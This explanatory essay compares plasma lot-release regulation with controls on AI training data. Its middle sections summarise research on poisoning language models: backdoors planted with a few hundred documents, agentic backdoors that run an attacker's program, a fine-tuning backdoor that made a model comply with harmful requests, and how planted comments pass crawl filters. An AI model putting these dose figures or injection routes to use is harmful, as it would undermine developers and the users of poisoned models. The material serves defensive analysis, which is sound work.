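Under US federal regulations (21 CFR 610.1, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Tests prior to release required for each lot*), a manufacturer may not release any lot until it has completed the tests that apply to it. Each test must come after all manufacturing steps that could affect its result. The manufacturer may disregard a result only if it establishes that the test was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product.

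Section 610.2 also lets the FDA request samples and test records from any lot and order the manufacturer to wait for its permission before selling. The FDA may give that order only if it considers this necessary for the product's safety, purity or potency, according to FindLaw's *Requests for samples and protocols; official release*.

For a product under full lot release, the manufacturer sends the FDA a protocol summarising how it made the lot and what its tests found, usually with some samples. FDA staff check the protocol against the approved specifications. FDA's *SOPP 8408.3* (2019), a procedure for its own staff, shows that government laboratories do not necessarily repeat the tests, but do so when the product's testing plan calls for it.

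The FDA aims to decide on a lot within 30 business days of receiving complete materials. FDA's *Lot Release* explains that the agency has no legal deadline, and a manufacturer can ask for a faster decision if there is a shortage.

The FDA checks some products less closely. Since 1993 it has had a procedure for moving an established product to surveillance, under which the manufacturer submits only some lots and can sell them without waiting for the agency's response. Other products are exempt from the requirement to send samples or a protocol for each lot, though the manufacturer's licence may require a summary in its annual report. All these manufacturers must still complete their own tests under section 610.1.

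### Lot release before HIV

Lot release is older than the HIV disaster and did not prevent it. Knowles, Phillips and colleagues trace federal licensing of biological products to a 1902 law that followed a fatal contamination, in *A holistic view of international regulations and industry standards*. The rule requiring tests on each lot appeared in its present place in the regulations in November 1973, about five years before the first known HIV infections in people with haemophilia. The FDA was also testing lots for hepatitis B in the 1970s. The concentrates that spread HIV could pass every required test because none was designed to detect HIV.

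Most of the later changes were to steps before the final release decision: donor tests for HIV and hepatitis C, validated inactivation and, in the late 1990s, NAT. The inventory hold and the deferral registry gave centres better ways to act on the results. Knowles and colleagues, who also work for the manufacturers' association, date EU-level legislation on these products to 1989. The common European procedure for official release took effect in April 1999, and a 2003 directive introduced the plasma master file.

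### Official release in Europe

EU law allows, but does not require, a member state to have an official laboratory check each lot before sale. Where a state uses this power, the manufacturer sends samples and its production records to one government-approved laboratory in the EU. EDQM, the European body that coordinates medicine standards and these laboratories, sets out the steps in its *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024).

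The laboratory has 60 days to review the records, test samples of the product and test every plasma pool used to make it for signs of viruses. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that all member states must recognise. A country where the manufacturer intends to sell the lot then has seven working days to object. That country can't repeat the release tests, though it may test the product once it is on the market.

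The procedure also stops manufacturers from seeking out a more lenient laboratory. Laboratories confidentially tell one another and regulators when a lot fails, or when a manufacturer withdraws a lot after a failed test but before the official decision. They can also test more extensively for a time after a change in the manufacturing process, a critical inspection or reports of harm to patients.

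The main addition compared with the American system is that a state laboratory tests every pool itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's results. The manufacturer still supplies the samples, so the test would not expose a company that deliberately sent plasma from a different pool.

### One positive in more than 25,000 pools

Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) tests plasma pools according to the European guidelines. NIBSC's *Plasma pool testing* reports that over ten years it tested more than 25,000 pools, made from over 25 million donations, and found one positive. That pool was destroyed unused. With a single positive, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one pool in a million to one in 4,500.

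One interpretation is that the earlier controls, donor selection and testing, removed nearly all donations with enough virus to show up in the pool test. The pools contained about 1,000 donations on average, so if one donation in 10,000 had carried that much virus, about 2,400 of the pools would have been positive.

The other interpretation is that the official test adds little. NIBSC tests all pools for hepatitis B surface antigen, HIV antibodies and hepatitis C genetic material. A donor in the early window period for HIV has no antibodies, so this HIV test would miss the donation even without dilution. At the illustrative risk of two per million above, 25 million donations would have included about 50 from the HIV window period, minus any that the hold removed. NIBSC's results would have been the same with or without them. The hepatitis C test is more direct, but the pool could still dilute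 a weakly infected donation too much for the test to detect.

Both interpretations are probably right, but about different donations. The record is good evidence that donations with established, easily detectable infections rarely reach a pool, but weak evidence about window-period donations. It also doesn't measure how well inactivation works, because the laboratory tests the pools before that stage. Manufacturers test the pools too and have no reason to submit one they know is positive, so NIBSC's figure is mainly a count of the positive pools they missed.

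The official test may still be worthwhile, because it can expose a mistake at a collection centre or in a company's laboratory, and because companies know that someone else will check their work. But if regulators had to choose between this test and virus inactivation, they should clearly keep inactivation.

### A release procedure for a corpus

AI developers could borrow several of these procedures, and the inventory hold may be the easiest to copy. A developer could store each new crawl for several months, then drop pages from any site found during that time to be hacked or fraudulent. The model would have less recent information, and the hold would miss planted text that no one discovered during the wait, just as the plasma hold can't catch an infected donor who never returns.

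The repeat-donor rule could work for training data because crawlers visit many pages more than once. A developer could accept a page only if its text had passed the filters in two crawls some weeks apart. This would exclude text that someone inserted and the site's editors soon removed, but it would also exclude a lot of legitimate new material.

A shared deferral registry would be harder to enforce for training data than for plasma. Developers already use blocklists of unwanted sites, but a banned publisher can get around them by registering another domain. A plasma donor has to show up in person and match a photograph.

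Following the master file's example, AI developers could record how many of each site's pages their filters reject. A site with an unusually high rejection rate would deserve investigation even if the filters seemed to be working, because it probably also supplies some bad pages that they miss. EMA takes the same position on collection centres with high infection rates.

Testing the finished corpus would run into the dilution problem. If 250 planted documents were spread through a billion documents, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of including at least one. But if all 250 came from one site with 10,000 pages, a random sample of 100 pages from that site would include at least one about 92 per cent of the time. Developers would therefore do better to test each source before mixing, as plasma laboratories do with mini-pools, though reviewers would still have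 to recognise a planted document when they saw one.

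## Poisoned documents and the question of dose

A few hundred planted documents are very hard to find by sampling a corpus of a billion. This would matter less if such rare documents were harmless. Earlier poisoning experiments suggested they might be, because they measured an attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1 per cent. In a corpus of several trillion tokens, that is several billion tokens, more than anyone is likely to plant. If an attack's success depends on this share, a larger corpus is safer because an attacker has to plant more text in it.

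### A near-constant number

The poisoned share of the training data mattered very little in the largest test so far. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well, so the larger ones trained on far more text. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus to create a backdoor, a behaviour (here, writing gibberish) that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

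The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million one, so the poisoned share of its tokens was 0.00016 per cent, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smaller model, but the effect was about the same. The team measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

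The team also tested a less crude behaviour than gibberish, making a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and continued its training on data that was 0.1 to 5 per cent poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting from an earlier or later point in training made no difference. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment, made each example less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

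The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a hundredfold increase in clean data clearly made very little difference.

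*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, where the backdoor was this time a hidden action by an AI agent. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence about dilution, but it shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

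### Clean data after the poison

Clean text had more effect when it came after the poison in training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. In one of these runs the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean text weakened the backdoor by a similar amount. In fine-tuning, a long enough run of clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

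Correcting the behaviour directly was much faster. The team gave the Pythia model 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know that might never choose the right examples.

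### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists written without the instruction, the copy responded in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the original lists alone did not have this effect.

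Their explanation is that clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model has no reason to connect the German with the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the best explanation. The researchers express this in a simple model, in which the fraction of the behaviour that carries over is

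L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *m* the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of task. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions also removed the effect in the experiment.

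This probably doesn't carry over directly to a web corpus. Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining, mostly on two small language models. They also found that once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the poison again. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would be far sparser than that. They cite earlier studies in which clean data simply diluted the poison. In one, poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the human preference data failed to produce a general backdoor.

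The result is still a reason for caution about testing sources separately. A laboratory can test a mini-pool of plasma on its own because any virus in it will be present whatever the manufacturer later adds. A developer who trained a small model on one source and saw nothing wrong could miss a behaviour that appears only when that source is mixed with others. Gammagard also became dangerous because the rest of the pool changed, although in that case the problem was probably the loss of antibodies that had restrained the virus.

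### A theory of general damage

Backdoors are only one kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison reduces a model's general ability to predict ordinary text. They varied the poisoned share of the corpus, ε, instead of the number of documents, and used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. In their training runs the damage approximately followed a power law:

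damage ≈ C × ε^*a*

Damage here means the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with a similar model trained without poison. The exponent *a* determines how much dilution helps. If the poisoned share falls to a tenth, the damage falls to a hundredth when *a* is 2, to a tenth when *a* is 1, and only to about a third when *a* is 0.5.

In most simple theories of learning, small changes in the data have smooth effects, and the exponent is 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. To see how this could happen, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler problem, in which a learner estimates many separate quantities from data with occasional extreme values. These values carry useful information, but a learner that gives them full weight also gives poison more influence, so the best strategy is to cap them. A parameter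 *q* describes how rare the extreme values are.

With the best cap, the exponent depends on how much data each quantity has. It is *q*/(*q* + 2) when data is limited and 2 − 2/*q* when data is ample. For *q* = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. When each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can overwhelm them, so dilution reduces the number of quantities the poison reaches but not the damage to each one. When data is ample, every quantity receives a little poison and the clean examples outweigh it. Dilution therefore helps more with ample data, except when extreme values are very common (*q* below about 1.24).

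Both exponents are above zero, so a larger corpus protects the model against this kind of damage. Suppose the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the corpus grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the sizes used in the smallest and largest standard runs of Souly and colleagues. The damage would fall to about 21 per cent of its earlier level with an exponent of 0.5, and to under 5 per cent with an exponent of 1.

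This doesn't contradict the near-constant number, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still have a backdoor. The poisoned Pythia model scored about the same as the original on standard tests. The theory neither supports nor refutes the finding about backdoors, but it suggests that the finding shouldn't be extended to a model's overall quality. Applying the theory to language models depends on assumptions that the researchers haven't yet established, and they caution that the power law may not hold at very small shares.

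### Whether planted text reaches the corpus

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker would first have to get it through crawling and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in public comments would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 crawled pages. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with their own text and ran the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters.

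The overall chance for a randomly chosen page is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, someone who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. That is a lot of work for one person, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting.

The estimate is probably too high for a casual attacker. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without an account. The researchers posted nothing on real sites and could not check for spam protection that runs on a website's own servers. They tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

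The researchers judged a second route, automated online advertising, unlikely to work. They found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data. Browsers load these adverts only after a page opens, by running code that Common Crawl does not run. The researchers then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that did run the code, and it still captured no text written by an advertiser.

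Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how much more often each model favoured that company than a model trained without the poison did. They set the poison as a share of tokens, but the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amounts can be calculated. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of poison at shares that differed tenfold.

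| Parameters | Poisoned share (%) | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01 | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001 | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01 | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001 | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1 | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01 | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.1 | 6 million | 20.1 |
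| 1.3 billion | 0.01 | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

We can learn little from the last two pairs because the effect levels off at about 20 points. The first pair fits the idea that the effect depends on the amount of poisoned data rather than its share of the training data. In the second, the larger model shifted noticeably less, so dilution may have had some effect. Unlike a backdoor, this behaviour has no trigger, and the results only partly support the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant.

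Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, only 2 to 3 points remained.

### Dose in plasma and dose in training

Suppose 1,000 infectious virus particles survive treatment and the pool fills 10,000 vials. Each vial contains 0.1 particles on average, and about 950 vials contain at least one. If the same particles were in a pool ten times as large, about 995 of its 100,000 vials would contain at least one. The chance that a given vial is contaminated falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the number of contaminated vials hardly changes.

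So dilution protects patients who use few vials. It can also reduce total infections if very small doses often fail to infect, as the Gammagard and Irish outbreaks suggest. A larger corpus gives a model neither benefit. Like a patient who receives every vial in the lot, the model trains on all 250 poisoned documents, however many clean ones the corpus contains.

The clean documents don't outweigh the poisoned ones the way they do in the ample-data case of Halder and colleagues, probably because a trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model has learned about it. This would also explain why unrelated clean text removed the German backdoor so slowly and a few direct corrections removed it so fast.

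Poisoning does seem to fail below some dose, since 100 documents were too few to produce gibberish. A filter could therefore be useful without being nearly perfect. One that removed 90 per cent of 1,000 poisoned documents would leave 100. The limit for parvovirus B19 is similar, in that manufacturers only have to keep the amount of virus low enough for later steps to deal with. But a plasma laboratory can measure how much B19 a pool contains, while a corpus developer doesn't know how many poisoned documents there are. The figure of 100 also applies only to one behaviour in models of a certain size.

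### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The models were also small by current standards. The largest training corpus had 260 billion tokens, while Dolma 3's finished mix has 5.93 trillion, nearly 23 times as many. Clean data grew by a similar factor across the experiment without weakening the gibberish backdoor. It is therefore reasonable to expect the number of poisoned documents needed for that behaviour to stay roughly constant in larger models, but this is an extrapolation.

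The figure of 250 does not carry over to a much more harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to operate a computer through typed commands. They planted text intended to make a model run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, no model ran the program, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

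Those documents were short, though. The paper's figures imply about 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. A fairer comparison is between 2,500 of the short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, and the 420,000 tokens that were enough for gibberish. At that dose the 4-billion-parameter model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and the smaller models did so on 0.1 per cent at most. The harmful behaviour was clearly harder to plant, whether one counts documents or tokens.

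Hu and colleagues succeeded with a far larger dose, 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. The results below are for the more effective of two types of trigger, at the end of all training.

| Parameters | Prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts (%) | Range across three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 |

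For the largest model, about half of all single attempts worked. With the other type of trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

All three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable at the same dose. If that trend continues, frontier models might need fewer poisoned documents than these small ones did. But no experiment here comes close to that size, and the runs varied widely.

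It is also unclear whether harmful behaviours require a constant number of poisoned documents, higher than 250, regardless of model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the attack worked on 20.8 per cent of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, and on 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The drop looks like dilution, but each figure comes from a single run.

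The studies' results also differ on whether later training removes the problem. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack survived three rounds of clean training, which taught the model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete computer tasks. Fine-tuning removed the German backdoor and most of the preference for one company. The corrective training for the German backdoor targeted that exact behaviour, while none of the three clean rounds dealt with the harmful command. Developers therefore can't rely on ordinary later training to remove a backdoor they don't know about.

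### An adversary who can adapt

Someone who plants poisoned documents can respond to the controls. Developers of open models publish their filters, so an attacker can find out what the filters remove. By contrast, HIV contamination of plasma was not deliberate, and the virus's window period did not get longer when laboratories introduced a better test.

Graf and colleagues simulated such an attacker by having a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters. The share that passed did not rise significantly. The filters score a whole page, so the wording of one comment probably makes little difference to the score. Real comments passed only slightly more often than planted ones (7.2 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent).

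This is only mildly reassuring. The filters check for properties such as language, length and quality. Nobody designed them to find poison, so there was little reason to disguise the planted comments from them. An attacker would have much more to gain by adapting to a filter that did look for poison. That could make the filter obsolete, whereas a heat treatment that destroyed HIV in 1985 still works.

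Souly and colleagues point out that the developer has one advantage over the attacker, who has to choose the poisoned documents first. The developer can inspect the data and the finished model later, using methods that the attacker could not have known about. Keeping the corpus and its provenance records makes this possible, much as stored plasma samples allow a laboratory to run a new test on an old pool.

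Plasma donors who concealed risks for money are a partial parallel to people who poison training data. A donor who needed the fee had a reason to deny injecting drugs and to try another centre after being turned away. Collection centres no longer depend on honest answers alone. But these donors gained nothing if a virus reached a patient, whereas a poisoner succeeds only if the contamination gets through and so has reason to keep trying. The long record of plasma controls against careless and dishonest donors is therefore poor evidence of how similar controls would perform against deliberate contamination.

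## China's sampling tests for training data

China expects companies to test samples of their training data before offering a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. This may be the closest legal counterpart to testing a plasma lot, because the rules set both a sample size and a pass mark. But a sample can pass with a few bad items in every hundred, and a poisoner may need only a few hundred documents in a whole corpus.

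### Three overlapping documents

Article 17 of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI calls for a security assessment. TC260, a national standards committee, explained how to do one in a technical document, TC260-003. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for European readers, describes the document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment.

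Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and another body issued GB/T 45654, which covers the whole service, from training data to complaints. It is available in English as SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). GB/T 45652 covers only data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Its Chinese text is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025).

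"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, as the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions points out. But according to its introduction, the general standard supports the official filing of AI services, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its service approved. The FDA's donor guidelines of March 1983 had a similar status.

### Testing sources and testing the corpus

A developer first takes a random sample from each proposed source. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the source again and may not train on its data if the sample exceeds the same limit. The developer must then filter all the remaining data. Finally, people check one sample of the corpus and software checks another.

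| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | Random, no minimum size | No more than 5% bad |
| Each source, after collection | Random, no minimum size | No more than 5% bad |
| Corpus, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Corpus, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The percentages are the same in all three documents, but the samples differ slightly. Under TC260-003 and the data standard, the developer draws the last two samples from the training data as a whole. Under the general standard, the developer repeats both tests for each type of data, such as text or images. The general standard includes these tests only in an annex of reference methods.

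The source tests have no minimum sample size, and a small sample makes a bad source more likely to pass. If a tenth of a website's pages are bad, a sample of 20 pages would contain no more than one bad page 39 per cent of the time, and the site would pass. With a sample of 100 pages, it would pass only 6 per cent of the time.

The definition of a source is also unclear. Under the general standard, a source can be a single domain name, a data provider or an entire open dataset. The data standard adds that each source must supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, so English text, for example, can have no more than 100 sources. A web crawl covers millions of domains, so a developer who trains on one presumably has to count some very large collection as a single source, and a thoroughly bad website can go undetected in a collection that is acceptable on average. The equivalent for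 plasma would be to test only the manufacturing pool and skip the mini-pools.

The 5 per cent limit is fixed, which gives it an advantage over the EMA's percentile-based alert limits for plasma collection centres. It would not rise if the whole web got worse.

The software test has a different weakness, because developers can test the corpus with the same keyword lists and classifiers they used to filter it. If they do, the filter has already removed nearly everything the test could flag, and the corpus will pass however much the filter missed. Under TC260-003, the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, and the classifiers must cover every listed risk, but the tools used for testing don't have to be different from those used for filtering. The manual sample is far smaller but probably more informative, because people may notice what the software doesn't.

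### Who tests, and what follows a failure

The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under TC260-003, it marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must all sign the report. The company submits the report when it files the service with the authorities.

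This is close to the protocol that an American plasma manufacturer sends to the FDA. But plasma manufacturers usually send samples too, whereas TC260-003 has no procedure for giving the regulator part of the corpus, so a company that drew a flattering sample could be hard to catch.

A developer can't use a source that fails its test. If a corpus fails the 96 or 98 per cent test, the company must explain the failure and either show that some other measure is equally effective or describe how it plans to meet the requirement. The report's overall conclusion is then that the company has partially met the requirements. A plasma lot that fails a required test can't go on sale, but TC260-003 does not specify whether the authorities must reject the filing when a corpus fails.

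The strictest rule applies to data that human annotators have labelled to teach a model particular tasks. Staff must check a sample from every batch and discard the whole batch if they find any illegal or harmful content. This is much more like rejecting a plasma lot, but these datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

Filing also applies to a service, not to a particular body of data. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, counted 1,245 completed filings by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications that call a filed model directly had gone through a simpler local registration. After an important change to a model, the general standard leaves the new assessment to the company. A filing is therefore more like a medicine's licence than the release of a lot.

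### What counts as harmful

An item fails the corpus test if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. These 29 also count towards the 5 per cent limit for sources. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

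The first group includes material that most countries would restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, and material that many protect, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the country's image. TC260-003 separately bans training on information that China blocks online. The data-source rules in the 2025 general standard don't repeat that ban, although developers must still filter out everything on the list.

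In a note on the draft data standard, CSET observes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) similarly argues that the Interim Measures, which require training data to come from "lawful sources", in practice exclude whatever the authorities censor.

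Hazardous technical knowledge gets much less attention. TC260-003 tells companies to watch for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, but its list of 31 risks does not mention such knowledge, so a reviewer would have to classify it under a broad heading such as national security.

One government can treat a document as a contaminant while another treats it as a reliable source. Plasma regulators never faced this problem, because hepatitis C is a contaminant in every country. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. The researchers further trained an open Meta model on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers regard this as laundering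 government-manipulated content. Those news items would presumably pass the Chinese tests, while an independent account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre might fail.

### Supporters, critics and signs of compliance

The best evidence in favour of the Chinese approach concerns chatbots' answers. Woo (2025), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China see some benefits. By some measures, Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that political content had always been the Party's priority, but that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other effects, especially on children. He added that Chinese chatbots questioned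 in English can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information.

These benefits are hard to attribute to the data tests because Chinese companies must also train their models to refuse certain questions and test the models' answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. Any of these measures could explain the difference.

There is some evidence that companies filter their training data. The developers of ChatGLM, a leading Chinese model, have written that companies sometimes remove sensitive keywords and blacklisted pages. But Woo also reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, and they concluded that companies add much of it after training. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots kept strictly to official positions on political questions, but either filtered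 training data or later controls could explain that.

A model may be able to answer questions about Tiananmen Square even if its training data passed the sampling tests. If a corpus of a billion documents contained a million pages on the subject, they would make up 0.1 per cent of it, far below the 2 to 4 per cent that the tests allow. Those pages would breach the separate duty to filter out all such content, but they would not by themselves cause the corpus to fail the tests.

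The number of completed filings shows that companies follow the procedure, but not how carefully they test. CAC's notice doesn't give pass rates or the number of failed applications. In its introduction to the general standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Chinese police also doubt companies' paperwork. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security said that filing is a condition of entry, not proof of safety, according to 财联社's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), a news-agency report. The bureau said the most common false signs of compliance are security equipment that companies buy but don't use and rules they announce but don't follow. It wants inspectors to ask whether a company can trace its data to the source, instead of whether it has a written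 policy.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

In the experiments described earlier, 250 planted documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If someone planted that many in a corpus of a billion documents, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample would need about 12 million documents. At a minute each, one person would need roughly 100 working years to read them.

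The software test samples 10 per cent of the corpus, or 100 million documents, so it is much more likely to include some of the planted ones. On average the sample would contain 25 of them, and the chance that it contained none is about four in a trillion. But a classifier trained on the 31 risks would probably not flag the gibberish experiment's documents, because they would be unlikely to fall under any of those risks.

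Even a classifier made for the purpose that caught every planted document would produce about 10,000 false alarms along with the 25 real ones if it wrongly flagged one good document in 10,000. If it made no mistakes, the corpus would still pass, because a pass rate of 98 per cent allows 20 million bad documents in a billion, 80,000 times as many as the attacker planted.

The data standard recommends that developers check for two kinds of poisoned data: large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant material that make a model worse overall, and smaller amounts with particular features that cause wrong answers in particular cases. The second kind includes backdoors. However, the check is optional in compliance assessments, and the standard sets no sample size or pass mark for it.

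### A mixed liquid and separate documents

A plasma laboratory can learn a lot from a tiny sample because the plasma has been mixed, so the sample includes some from every donor. One millilitre is a four-millionth of a 4,000-litre pool, yet it would still contain about 2,000 copies of viral genetic material from the most heavily infected donation considered earlier. Detection then depends only on whether the test is sensitive enough to find the diluted virus.

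By comparison, 4,000 documents are one part in 250,000 of a billion-document corpus. That share is 16 times as large as the millilitre's share of the plasma pool, yet the sample will almost certainly contain none of the attacker's documents. Unlike plasma donations, documents stay separate when developers mix them, so each one is either in the sample or absent from it. Sampling a corpus is therefore more like opening a few finished vials to look for a rare virus, which plasma manufacturers know is a poor test.

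Training does mix the documents, in a sense, because each one can affect the finished model. Checking models regularly for backdoors, as the general standard requires, is therefore more promising than sampling more of the corpus. Assessors look for a technical method and for records that the company used it. But the standard doesn't specify the method, and a backdoor can be seen only when someone happens to use the trigger. Testing for a virus is easier because the laboratory knows which genetic sequence to look for.

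### Where sampling works

The manual test measures common contamination very well. The table below shows how often a corpus would pass the test if the reviewers made no mistakes.

| Bad items in the corpus | Expected in a sample of 4,000 | Chance of passing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in a billion | 0.001 | Practically 100 |
| 3% | 120 | 99.99 |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96 |
| 4% | 160 | 52 |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7 |
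| 5% | 200 | 0.2 |

A sample of 4,000 items is enough to tell a corpus that is 3 per cent bad from one that is 5 per cent bad, almost regardless of whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. The same sample could estimate the share of spam, pornography or machine-written text, if reviewers can recognise it. It can't show that something is absent. If reviewers found nothing bad in 4,000 documents, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 0.075 per cent, or 750,000 documents in a billion. That limit is too high for illegal images, where even one may be too many.

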